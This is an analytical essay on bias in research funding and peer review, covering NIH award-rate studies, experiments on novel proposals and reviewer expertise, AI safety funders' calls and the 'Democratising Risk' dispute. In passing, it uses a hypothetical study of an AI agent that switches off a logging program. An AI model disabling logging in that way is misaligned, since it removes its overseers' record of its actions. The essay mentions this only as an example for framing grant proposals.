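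Hoppe and colleagues concluded that reviewers seemed to prefer some topics to others. They argued that a topic could have a low award rate only if many panels disfavoured it, because up to 49 panels reviewed applications on a single topic and the percentile ranks already corrected for strict panels. According to *Research topic contributes to persistent gap in NIH research grants* (2019), Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, saw two possible explanations: reviewers might be biased against these topics, or the methods used in those fields might need "an upgrade".

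### Equal scores and unequal funding

A third possibility was that the institutes made a difference, because the panels' scores are only one part of the decision. Michael Lauer, one of Hoppe's co-authors, led a reanalysis that also took account of the institutes, *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021). It covered the 96,697 applications that the NIH was reviewing for the first time. The NIH funded 9% of them overall, but the National Eye Institute funded 15.5% of its share and the institute for arthritis and skin diseases only 6.1%.

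A small example shows how this can produce a gap in funding rates between topics even when reviewers favor neither. Suppose institutes A and B each receive 1,000 proposals, and A can afford to fund 15% of them but B only 6%. Scientists submit 1,000 proposals on topic X, mostly to A, and 1,000 on topic Y, mostly to B. Reviewers give the two topics the same spread of scores, and each institute funds its proposals in order of score.

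| | Funded by institute A | Funded by institute B | Total funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic X | 120 of 800 (15%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 132 of 1,000 (13.2%) |
| Topic Y | 30 of 200 (15%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 78 of 1,000 (7.8%) |

Topic X does much better overall, although both topics have the same success rate at each institute. A proposal that reviewers rank just inside the top 10% is funded at institute A but rejected at institute B. If reviewers had marked down topic Y, it would also have done worse than X within each institute, so the topics should be compared within institutes.

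Lauer and colleagues made a similar comparison on the real data. They picked out the 15 topics that accounted for half of all applications from Black scientists and compared them with the other 133:

| | 15 topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Applications discussed | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| Median score (lower is better) | 40 | 39 |
| Median percentile rank (lower is better) | 34 | 33 |
| Applications funded | 8.2% | 8.8% |

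Panels treated the two groups almost identically, but the NIH funded the 15 topics slightly less often. In a statistical model of the funding decision, the estimated effect of being in one of these topics was −0.044 before adjusting for the institute's award rate and −0.005 after. At the NIH's overall award rate, these estimates correspond to disadvantages of about 0.7 percentage points and less than 0.1 percentage points. The uncertainty range for the adjusted estimate runs from about half a point against the 15 topics to a third of a point in their favour, so the data rule out a large remaining disadvantage but not a small one.

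Neither topic nor the institute's award rate accounts for most of the racial gap. In this model, adjusting for topic reduced the gap by 5%, and adjusting for the award rate reduced it by 14%. The 5% is much lower than the figure in the original study, partly because Lauer and colleagues counted all first-time applications, whether or not a panel had discussed them, and only distinguished the 15 topics from the rest.

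### What the reanalysis leaves open

Four NIH employees wrote the reanalysis, and the NIH has an interest in clearing its reviewers. But they published anonymised data and their code so that others could check the result.

The result concerns the 15 topics as a group and doesn't establish that reviewers treat every topic alike. Across all 148 topics, the award rate that Lauer and colleagues predicted from the institutes alone had a correlation of 0.62 with the actual rate. Squaring this gives 0.38, so the institutes account for a bit over a third of the variation between topics. Chance accounts for some of the rest. A topic of average size had about 650 applications, and chance alone would typically move its award rate about 1.1 percentage points from its true value. Reviewers' preferences and differences in quality could also have contributed.

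Similar scores can also hide a penalty, as they can at conferences, if the proposals on a disfavoured topic are better than average. Hoppe and colleagues found a pattern that hints at this. Grants on the topics with the lowest award rates led to more influential papers, measured by citations relative to similar work, than grants on the topics with the highest rates. They also found that reviewers' scores did not predict citations. This makes it less convincing to attribute the difference to a stricter cutoff, on the reasoning that an institute that funds only its best 6% of proposals should end up with stronger projects than one that funds 15%. However, they warn against treating influence as quality.

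It would also be too simple to say that the poorer institutes had less money for each proposal. Lauer and colleagues list each institute's budget for 2015, and dividing it by the number of first-time applications over the five years gives a rough comparison:

| Institute | First-time applications | Funded | 2015 budget per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 2,026 | 15.5% | $338,000 |
| General medical sciences | 9,781 | 12.9% | $242,000 |
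| Cancer | 15,906 | 6.6% | $311,000 |
| Minority health | 829 | 6.2% | $324,000 |

The eye institute and the minority health institute had almost the same budget relative to the number of applications, yet the eye institute funded two and a half times as large a share of its applications. Institutes have to pay for many things besides new R01 grants, including projects they have already started, and their priorities affect how much they leave for new R01s. A preference for some topics could therefore influence funding through these spending decisions without affecting reviewers' scores. Whether that counts as bias depends on why the institute made those decisions. Lauer and colleagues showed where most of the disadvantage for the 15 topics arose, but this does not establish whether it was fair.

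### How reviewers scored novel proposals

A proposal can do badly because its topic has long been unpopular or because nobody has tried anything like it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied the second problem in a competition for research ideas about an endocrine (hormone) disease. The medical school running it received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages, and offered $2,500 to each of the best 12. Winners also had a better chance in a later round with $1 million in grants.

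The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's own faculty. About a third had published on the disease, a third hadn't but had coauthored papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. Each evaluator scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other evaluators thought. This produced 2,130 scores, about 14 for each proposal.

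To measure how close an evaluator was to a proposal, the team used the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. A professional librarian gave each proposal about 12 keywords from a list of 26,579. The researchers then compared these with the keywords on the evaluator's own publications. If **p** lists the proposal's keywords and **e** counts how often each keyword appears on the evaluator's papers, their similarity is

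(**p** · **e**) / (|**p**| |**e**|).

This is 0 if they share no keywords and 1 if the evaluator's papers use the same keywords in the same proportions. The team ranked all the pairs from closest to most distant.

They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if three of those pairs were new, its novelty would be 3/66, or 4.5%. They ranked the proposals on this measure too.

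Evaluators whose own work was closer to a proposal scored it lower. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest ones did (95% range about 0.2 to 1.5). Because Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random and compared scores for the same proposal, the proposal's quality can't explain the difference. They think experts notice more problems. They found little sign that experts were protecting their own interests, since the effect grew steadily with closeness and did not jump for the closest evaluators.

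Highly novel proposals also got lower scores. The estimated difference between the least and the most novel was 2.67 points, but this assumes a straight-line relationship, which the data did not follow. Scores rose with novelty at first, so proposals with some new combinations did better than those with none, and the drop was mainly among the most novel fifth.

This second result is less secure because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the author's publications and citations, and for the proposal's subject and features such as length. They had this information for only 689 scores, which at 14 scores per proposal would cover about 50 proposals. They think other differences between the proposals are unlikely to explain the result after these adjustments, but they accept that highly novel ideas may be worse on average. If most of them fail, a lower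 score for likely impact could be accurate.

Some economists think novel proposals do worse partly because of how funders combine scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies usually fund proposals by their average score, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A proposal that one reviewer loves and another dislikes can then lose to one that both find acceptable. This could plausibly affect work on extinction risk, but Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. Evaluators tended to agree in scoring novel proposals lower, so combining the scores differently would not have helped much.

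### Experts who favour their own area

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found a different result in a study of NIH panels. Reviewers were better at telling good projects from bad ones in their own area, but they were also biased in favour of that area. The benefit of their knowledge was at least as large as the harm from their bias, so Li warns that replacing them with impartial outsiders might make decisions worse.

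To separate favouritism from quality, Li used the fact that panels have both permanent and temporary members. The appendix, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, compares applicants whose work was cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants were of statistically similar quality. If those cited by more permanent members win more grants, quality is unlikely to be the reason.

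The two studies are compatible, because Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, while Boudreau's evaluators did neither. An expert may see more flaws in a proposal close to their own work but still argue for it in a meeting, especially if they know and respect the applicant. Li also measured closeness by citations, while Boudreau and colleagues used subject keywords.

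Favouritism can affect a field before anyone applies. In an interview with Love in *When the experts are biased*, Li asks whether a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field would put as much effort into her research or her application. If she doesn't, her expectation of bias will make her proposals weaker, but a comparison of equally strong proposals will show no penalty against her field.

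### Seeing other reviewers' scores

On many grant panels, reviewers learn their colleagues' opinions before settling on a final score. In *Conservatism Gets Funded*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects reviewers in two medical research competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After an evaluator had scored a proposal, the researchers showed them a made-up range of scores and attributed it to other reviewers. The evaluator could then change their own score, on a scale of 1 to 8 in one competition and 1 to 9 in the other.

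Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, relative to those who saw similar scores. Evaluators who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. In the second competition, evaluators also had to explain their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores wrote more about the proposal's weaknesses, while those who had seen higher or similar scores more often wrote that they trusted their own judgement or agreed with the others.

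The difference between 0.76 and 0.45 probably overstates the asymmetry. Evaluators who had given a top score could only be shown lower ones, and those who had given a bottom score could only be shown higher ones, so the groups shown lower and higher scores had started from different opinions. When Lane and colleagues looked only at middling scores, where evaluators could have been shown either, the changes were −0.63 after lower scores and +0.56 after higher ones. This difference could easily be due to chance. It grew again after further adjustments, and the changes were −0.91 and +0.51 in a comparison of the same evaluators' responses to different proposals.

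Even the larger estimates imply a modest effect on the average. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal a 7 and another gives it a 4, and each then sees the other's score. If the first comes down by 0.76 and the second goes up by 0.45, the mean falls from 5.5 to 5.35. With the figures for middling scores, it falls only to about 5.47. (The experiment showed evaluators a range that seemed to come from several people, so a single colleague's score might have less influence.)

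Small changes in scores can still decide who gets funded. The researchers looked at cases where the made-up scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Evaluators lowered their scores in 40 of these 160 cases and raised them in 14. In one competition, only six of the ten proposals that would have won on the original scores would also have won on the revised ones. In the other, three of five would have.

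Lane and colleagues suggest that sharing scores leads funders to choose safe projects over risky ones. They didn't measure how risky the proposals were, so this is an inference. A proposal can have many weaknesses because it is ambitious or because its author was careless.

### Novel papers at 49 journals

The best evidence against a general dislike of novelty comes from journals. *Is novel research worth doing* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used confidential review files from two publishers, covering 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical science journals.

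Here novelty meant citing unusual combinations of journals. For every pair of journals in a manuscript's reference list, the team calculated how much less often they appeared together in earlier papers than expected by chance. They based a manuscript's novelty on its more unusual pairs and its conventionality on its typical pair. A manuscript that added a few surprising sources to a familiar set could therefore be both novel and conventional.

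Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (95% range 3.3 to 8.6), a substantial advantage given an overall acceptance rate of 32%. The most conventional fifth had a larger advantage, 19.9 points over the least conventional, although at *Cell* conventional papers did worse. At most of these journals, putting a new idea in a familiar setting seems to be the safest strategy.

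Editors did more than referees to advantage novel papers. Across all the journals with referee data, referees' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty. But editors sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the difference was 14.5 points. Referees clearly preferred novel papers only at the physical science journals, where they recommended the most novel fifth 5.8 points more often. Editors can reject a paper without consulting anyone, as Growiec found with his paper on extinction, but on average these editors favoured novel work.

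Broad papers fared worse than novel ones. Acceptance rates were about 4.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the variety of journals a paper cited for its length, although this held mainly at *Cell Reports*. An AI safety paper that draws on philosophy and economics as well as computer science could have the same problem at a journal that publishes work from one field.

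These findings don't contradict those from the medical school, because journals judge finished work and funders judge plans. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention a theory that researchers with novel papers can persuade sceptical reviewers by showing them results, which grant applicants don't yet have. Researchers may also hold back their most unusual papers unless the results are very strong. The comparison adjusted for factors such as the number of authors and references, but novelty wasn't assigned at random here either.

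### Applying this to AI safety proposals

The comparison that Lauer and colleagues made would work in any field. If a government agency funds fewer AI safety proposals than proposals on faster training, the first check is whether both kinds competed for the same money. For that, the agency would need to publish the scores and success rates within each programme. Judging the complaint about funders who specialise in existential risk would require the same kind of data. The size of each programme's budget is a separate question for the people who set it.

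The topics in the NIH studies are a reasonable parallel for the broad complaint that reviewers think less of safety as a subject, but a poor one for the complaint about contested framings. Many computer scientists deny that AI could cause human extinction, whereas hardly any medical researcher denies that some groups are in worse health than others, even if a reviewer may find research on health disparities less exciting than research on cells.

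Novelty also differs from having a contested premise. People have been proposing work on extinction risk from AI for years, so a reviewer can both reject the premise and find the proposal unoriginal. In the invented paper about an AI agent that switches off a logging program, adding a sentence about extinction to the introduction would barely change the reference list, so both versions would be about equally novel on the measure used for the 49 journals. The penalty for novelty at the medical school is therefore little evidence of how reviewers would treat the extinction version, though it may apply to early work on an untried safety method.

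The result on expertise is awkward for safety researchers who want reviewers from their own field, because such reviewers were harsher at the medical school. If a funder sent safety proposals to evaluators at the 80th percentile of distance and other proposals to evaluators at the 30th, the safety proposals would gain about 0.43 points (half of 0.86) over the others. Li's results suggest that specialists would help applicants they knew and could speak up for. In a field as small as AI safety, specialists would often recognize the applicants, even from an anonymous proposal. None of the reviewers in these studies were judging a field whose premise outsiders reject, so distant reviewers might be much less generous to a proposal about extinction than to one about hormones.

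One panel member's hostility could also influence the others. If a reviewer gives a safety proposal a very low score because they find its motivation absurd, colleagues who see the score may go back and look for faults. A funder could test for this without running an experiment. It could have panel members submit scores before they see anyone else's, then keep the scores from before and after discussion. It could then check whether safety proposals' scores drop more during discussion than those of other proposals that started with the same scores.

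## Who funds AI safety research and which proposals are refused

At the NIH, budgets and priorities caused most of the disadvantage for one group of topics, and reviewers' scores caused little of it. An AI safety proposal also depends on decisions made before a panel judges it, because someone has to open a programme that could pay for it and write a call for proposals whose wording makes it eligible.

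Each of these decisions can disadvantage a field, and their effects multiply. Suppose a programme is open in half the years when a team has a proposal ready, 60% of the team's ideas are eligible under its wording, and the panel funds 10% of eligible proposals. The team's chance of a grant is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3%. Opening the programme every year would double that chance, as would funding 20% of eligible proposals, but only the panel's decisions produce scores that anyone could check for bias.

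### Four sources of money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research, mostly at American universities. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered researchers $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, up to five of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million. It later announced $10.9 million in NSF funding for 11 projects.

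NSF's partners were Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mostly distributes their money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which combines money from governments, companies and foundations. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners raised this to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions.

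Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of funders, estimates that the fund gave about $3 million in 2025.

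| Open call | Money | Applications | Projects funded | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023–24 | $20 million planned | – | 11 announced | NSF staff, advised by outside experts |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 800+ | 60 | UK AISI's advisers, then an independent panel and a board |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | about $40 million planned | – | – | The foundation's staff |

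The dashes are numbers that the funders do not appear to have published.

### Which framings the wording admits

NSF wanted researchers to state exactly what safety meant for their system and to support any claim of safety with experiments or proofs. The failures it wanted to prevent included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what safety researchers call misalignment. The programme description does not mention extinction or loss of human control.

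Several of the 11 projects NSF announced are about robots, self-driving cars or power grids. Two are about generative AI. One of these, at Harvard, aims for mathematical assurance that such systems will not stray from their intended behaviour in the near and long term.

NSF also excluded research on protecting systems against adversaries. This ruled out much of the work classified as AI safety in the conference data, where adversarial robustness and red-teaming are two of the four biggest subfields. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, listed jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent) among its favourite topics. The same proposal could therefore be ineligible for NSF's programme but especially welcome in Open Philanthropy's, even though Open Philanthropy helped to pay for both.

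Open Philanthropy divided its call for proposals into 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and warned of a "high bar" for three others: new model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning a superintelligence. It advised applicants who could work in other areas to avoid these three.

Open Philanthropy set this high bar even though it took the danger seriously. It wrote in the same call that AI systems might develop goals of their own and that, once they far exceed human abilities, preventing undesired behaviour will matter for humanity's survival. It also admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. A proposal for a conceptual paper like the one by Ngo and his co-authors, which ICML found too speculative, would therefore have faced a stricter test even from people who shared its premise.

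UK AISI wrote the contested premise into the eligibility rules. Projects had to address one of two challenges in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try to. An applicant who wanted to argue that AI systems will never try to do this would have struggled to show that the proposal was relevant. The rules were otherwise broad. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theory and experiments and would accept governance or policy work that suited its priorities.

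Under these rules, the better framing for the invented study of an agent that switches off a logging program depends on the funder. The reliability version would have clearly fit NSF's program, and the sentence about extinction would have added little. The extinction version fits UK AISI better, because a company losing its records is not much of a threat to collective security. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposal to its concerns about misaligned AI. The sentence about extinction could therefore help a proposal qualify for a grant, even though it might lower a paper's review scores at a conference.

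This gives applicants a reason to adapt their framing to the funder. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. UK AISI values the work because it could make training results easier to predict and steer. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. A general machine learning programme might have funded that test too.

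### How the funders choose

An NSF programme officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts, who judge its potential to advance knowledge and benefit society. In this programme, they also judged its plan for establishing safety. The officer then makes a recommendation to a division director. NSF let Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures see anonymous reviews and panel summaries but made the award decisions itself. It also barred their employees from taking part in proposals.

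NSF returned proposals without expert review if they lacked a required section, or if they were for more than $800,000 and included no plan to experiment on an actual system. A team with a purely theoretical idea could therefore apply only for a grant of $800,000 or less.

The Alignment Project made most of its refusals quickly. Applicants submitted a short expression of interest, and UK AISI's advisers, called research sponsors, checked the eligible submissions. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the results. If the advisers kept to it, they and their colleagues handled more than 110 applications a day.

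They shortlisted 101 proposals, at most 12.6% of the total. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its proposal with a sponsor. Sponsors did not sit on the final panel, because they might have argued for proposals they had helped to write. The programme funded 60 of the 101, so about 94% of all refusals happened at the first stage. Applicants refused at that stage got no individual feedback.

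Proposals had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the results would be of practical use) and the team's capacity to deliver. This rule can disadvantage unusual work, because an outstanding mark for innovation cannot make up for a weakness elsewhere, as it could if the panel averaged the scores. If a typical proposal has a 90% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others, it has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing all five. If reviewers are unsure whether a theoretical proposal is actionable and pass it on that criterion only half the time, its chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33%. UK AISI also let each funder in the coalition apply its own criteria, but did not list them.

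Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest and aimed to answer within two weeks. For small grants, staff expected to need only some further information and a short video call. The process has since become faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea.

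Because so few people are involved, an unconventional proposal needs only one or two enthusiasts, whereas on a large panel less enthusiastic reviewers might have outweighed them. But if the investigator finds the idea unconvincing, there may be no second opinion.

### What a 7.5% success rate means

The Alignment Project is the only one of these programmes whose success rate can be calculated. It funded 60 of at least 800 applications, or at most 7.5%.

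In a programme that spends its entire budget, the success rate is

s = B / (N × g),

where B is the budget, N is the number of applications and g is the average grant. Here £27 million / (800 × £450,000) gives 7.5%. If the coalition had stayed at £15 million and made grants of the same average size, it could have funded only 33 projects, and the rate would have been 4.2%. The reviewers could have thought equally well of the field in both cases.

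In a dedicated call, safety proposals also compete only with each other. As with a quota, a penalty that reviewers apply equally to all of them does not reduce the money that goes to safety research. In a general computer science programme, the same penalty would shift money to other subjects. A dedicated call can still reveal a bias between framings or methods, such as a preference for experiments over philosophy, but only if the funder publishes results for each.

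The applicants also differ. Open Philanthropy encouraged researchers who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply, and asked them to set a low bar for submitting ideas. A funder that asks for 300 words from anyone curious will refuse a larger share than one that requires a 15-page project description, as NSF did. The Alignment Project drew applications from 42 countries, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 funded projects span eight countries.

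Counting only full applications gives a much higher success rate of at least 59%, since at most 101 teams submitted one. This rate makes the programme look more generous than it was, because UK AISI had already eliminated most applicants and helped the remaining teams to improve.

### When a call closes

NSF has archived its programme. This isn't evidence that it lost interest in safety, since it had planned only two rounds from the start.

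UK AISI told unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project that they could revise their proposals for a later round, and it expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. It now states in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This change may matter more to the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants than reviewers' opinions of their work.

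Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance proposals in January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that staff will spend more of their time looking for gaps and addressing them directly. Coefficient Giving still expected its governance spending to grow. Funding for a field can therefore increase while researchers the funder does not already know have fewer ways to apply for it.

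AI safety funders seem to be short of people who can assess proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, claims that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have reason to make the job sound important, but Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main constraint. If staff time is that scarce, the proposals that take longest to understand are likely to be at a disadvantage. Investigating an unfamiliar applicant with a new theory may take weeks, while assessing an established group with a record of similar projects takes much less time.

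### Political direction in the United States

Governments can also decide that a topic is no longer eligible. In April 2025 NSF announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech. It also cancelled existing grants, including ones on misinformation and diversity. These projects had already passed peer review, so reviewers' opinions can't explain the cancellations.

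In June 2025 the Commerce Department also renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following month, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's framework for managing AI risks. But the plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness. The administration was therefore hostile to some research on AI's social effects but supported several core subjects of technical safety, under names that avoid the word "safety".

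Courts reversed some of the cancellations. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore many grants to University of California researchers, and the government appealed. The judge considered whether the agencies had acted lawfully and did not assess the quality of the research.

Earlier administrations also had priorities. In its 2023 call, NSF told applicants that it considered diversity "central to the programs, projects, and activities it considers and supports". Applicants have to adapt when an administration's priorities change, and rewording their proposals makes it harder to track what happened to their topics. For example, fewer grants mentioning fairness could mean less research on fairness or only less use of the word.

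### Whether philanthropy favours AI safety

The opposite complaint is that safety research now has privileged access to money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, over 17 times the total budget of NSF's programme. Researchers who study fairness or the basic theory of learning could reasonably object that they have no equivalent source of funding.

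This is a strong argument against the idea that nobody will pay for safety research, but a weaker argument that funders are biased. A foundation that announces a programme for AI safety never compares those proposals with ones on image compression, so it isn't misjudging the latter. The disagreement is about how much money each subject should get. Settling it would require knowing the total spending on each from every source, including companies, which have commercial reasons to pay for more capable systems.

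Not all philanthropists prefer safety either. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses more on beneficial uses of AI and on accelerating capabilities than on safety. Most safety papers at the main conferences may not depend on dedicated safety funding, since only about one in six of the 2026 papers checked had a verified link to the dedicated safety community.

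The money is also concentrated. The bulletin's estimates for 2025 add up to about $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving provided $400 million, or 72%. Some grants may be counted twice, and the $400 million covers broader categories than the foundation's own figure of $351 million. Anyone whose approach the foundation's staff don't believe in has to turn to the other funders, which together have much less to offer. This affects safety researchers with unfashionable theories as well as people who dispute the danger, and some critics of the field fear losing grants for their criticism.

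Large grants to a few organisations account for much of the recent growth. Coefficient Giving mentions $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. These multi-year or start-up grants come to nearly $300 million, not far below its total for 2025. According to the bulletin, the foundation usually finds grants through its own research, not through applications. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets.

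### Missing records of refused proposals

The most basic figure missing for NSF is the number of proposals it received. NSF keeps reviews confidential but gives each applicant a copy of their own. Applicants could pool these copies, but those who felt badly treated would be the most likely to take part. Open Philanthropy had access to reviews and panel summaries, which would have allowed a more complete analysis, but it doesn't seem to have published one.

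UK AISI has released more information than the other funders, but not the topics of the proposals it refused or the criteria they failed. This information would show whether philosophical or highly speculative proposals were more likely than others to fail on actionability or feasibility. UK AISI also encouraged unsuccessful applicants to two of its earlier programmes to apply to the Alignment Project. If any of them submitted much the same proposal again, UK AISI could check how often the second set of reviewers disagreed with the first, as NeurIPS did with its two committees.

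The most useful figures for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would be the numbers of applications and awards in the favourite, ordinary and high-bar areas. These would still leave out researchers who followed the advice to avoid the high-bar areas, just as conference data leave out papers that researchers never submit. The Long-Term Future Fund's recent decisions are even harder to follow because, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund hasn't posted a payout report in a long time. One exception is Manifund, a platform for small grants where, according to the bulletin, everything is public, so outsiders may be able to compare the projects that got funding there with those that didn't.

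When a funder's staff look for projects themselves, there is no list of refused proposals. The funder could still record which ideas its staff considered and why they dropped them. Without such a record, researchers the funder didn't contact can't tell whether its staff rejected their ideas or had never heard of them.

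## "Democratising Risk" and the critics of existential-risk research

Some critics of existential-risk research work in the field they criticise and depend on the same few donors as their colleagues. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a preprint arguing that their field relied on unusual values and poor methods. Cremer then wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared losing grants.

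The donors Cremer and Kemp (2021) worried about belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Democratising Risk* notes that one of them, Open Philanthropy, had given Cremer's institute over $14 million.

### The criticism and the proposals

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think technologically enhanced beings could live much better lives than ours. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible, including that of people who don't exist yet. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

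The approach affects what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions are still the most popular in the field, counts any permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. His definition covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

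It also affects priorities. "Democratising Risk" cites one estimate, which it describes as low, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or ten billion, expected lives, more than everyone alive today. This result depends on giving possible people the same weight as existing ones.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be right, but they think it is dangerous for a field that affects everyone to rely on such a view, especially if it could be used to justify extreme measures. They propose studying how extinction might happen separately from the ethics of extinction, borrowing methods from other fields of risk assessment, recruiting a more diverse group of researchers, and making policy recommendations more democratically.

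One objection is that much less exotic values can lead to similar priorities. In the online discussion of the paper, someone who recommends grants gave the example of a person who wants eight billion ordinary humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years and values each future generation at 1% of the present one. If people live 80 years, that is 10¹³ future people, who together count for about 12 times as much as everyone alive now.

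### Cremer's account of writing it

Cremer writes in her forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) that the published text was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it. Many engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others accused her and Kemp of bad intentions or a lack of rigour. The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish, whether the scholars they criticised would be upset, and whether donors would stop funding them and their institutions.

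According to Cremer, some reviewers told her and Kemp that the field already welcomed criticism, then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending donors. She said senior scholars had told them privately that they could lose their funding for criticising central figures, though she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

She also claims that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. But she and Kemp deliberately chose about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical, which weakens the correlation as evidence of bias. If most of those sceptics came from the movement, the correlation would appear even if every reviewer judged the paper fairly.

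Cremer also says that reviewers applied a double standard, demanding far more evidence for democracy than the field had ever demanded for differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the reviews.

### Replies from reviewers and funders

Some of the criticism concerned the paper's quality. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an existential-risk researcher who had read a draft, called it polemical, according to Cremer. She says he recommended concentrating on one section and also comparing the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives, suggestions she says conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh joined the discussion only to deny that he had posted under another name, and said he had not read the final version.

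Other readers raised more specific objections. Cremer and Kemp wrote that democracies make war less likely, but one commenter pointed out that the theory they cited concerns only wars between democracies. Another objected that the paper presented Bostrom as arguing for mass surveillance, when he had discussed it as a possible response to a hypothetical situation and described its dangers at length. Cremer replied that what mattered was how readers would interpret Bostrom's article, which he had published in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. A reviewer could have raised either objection without being hostile to criticism.

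The reviewers might also have been reacting partly to the involvement of Émile Torres, a prominent and much-disliked critic of longtermism who had worked on an early draft. Cremer says that the people who discouraged publication did not know Torres had been involved, and that she and Kemp parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content.

The funders who replied said they would not punish anyone for such a paper. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help people find money for in-depth criticism. The head of EA Funds, a group of grant funds, also wanted to support critiques. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

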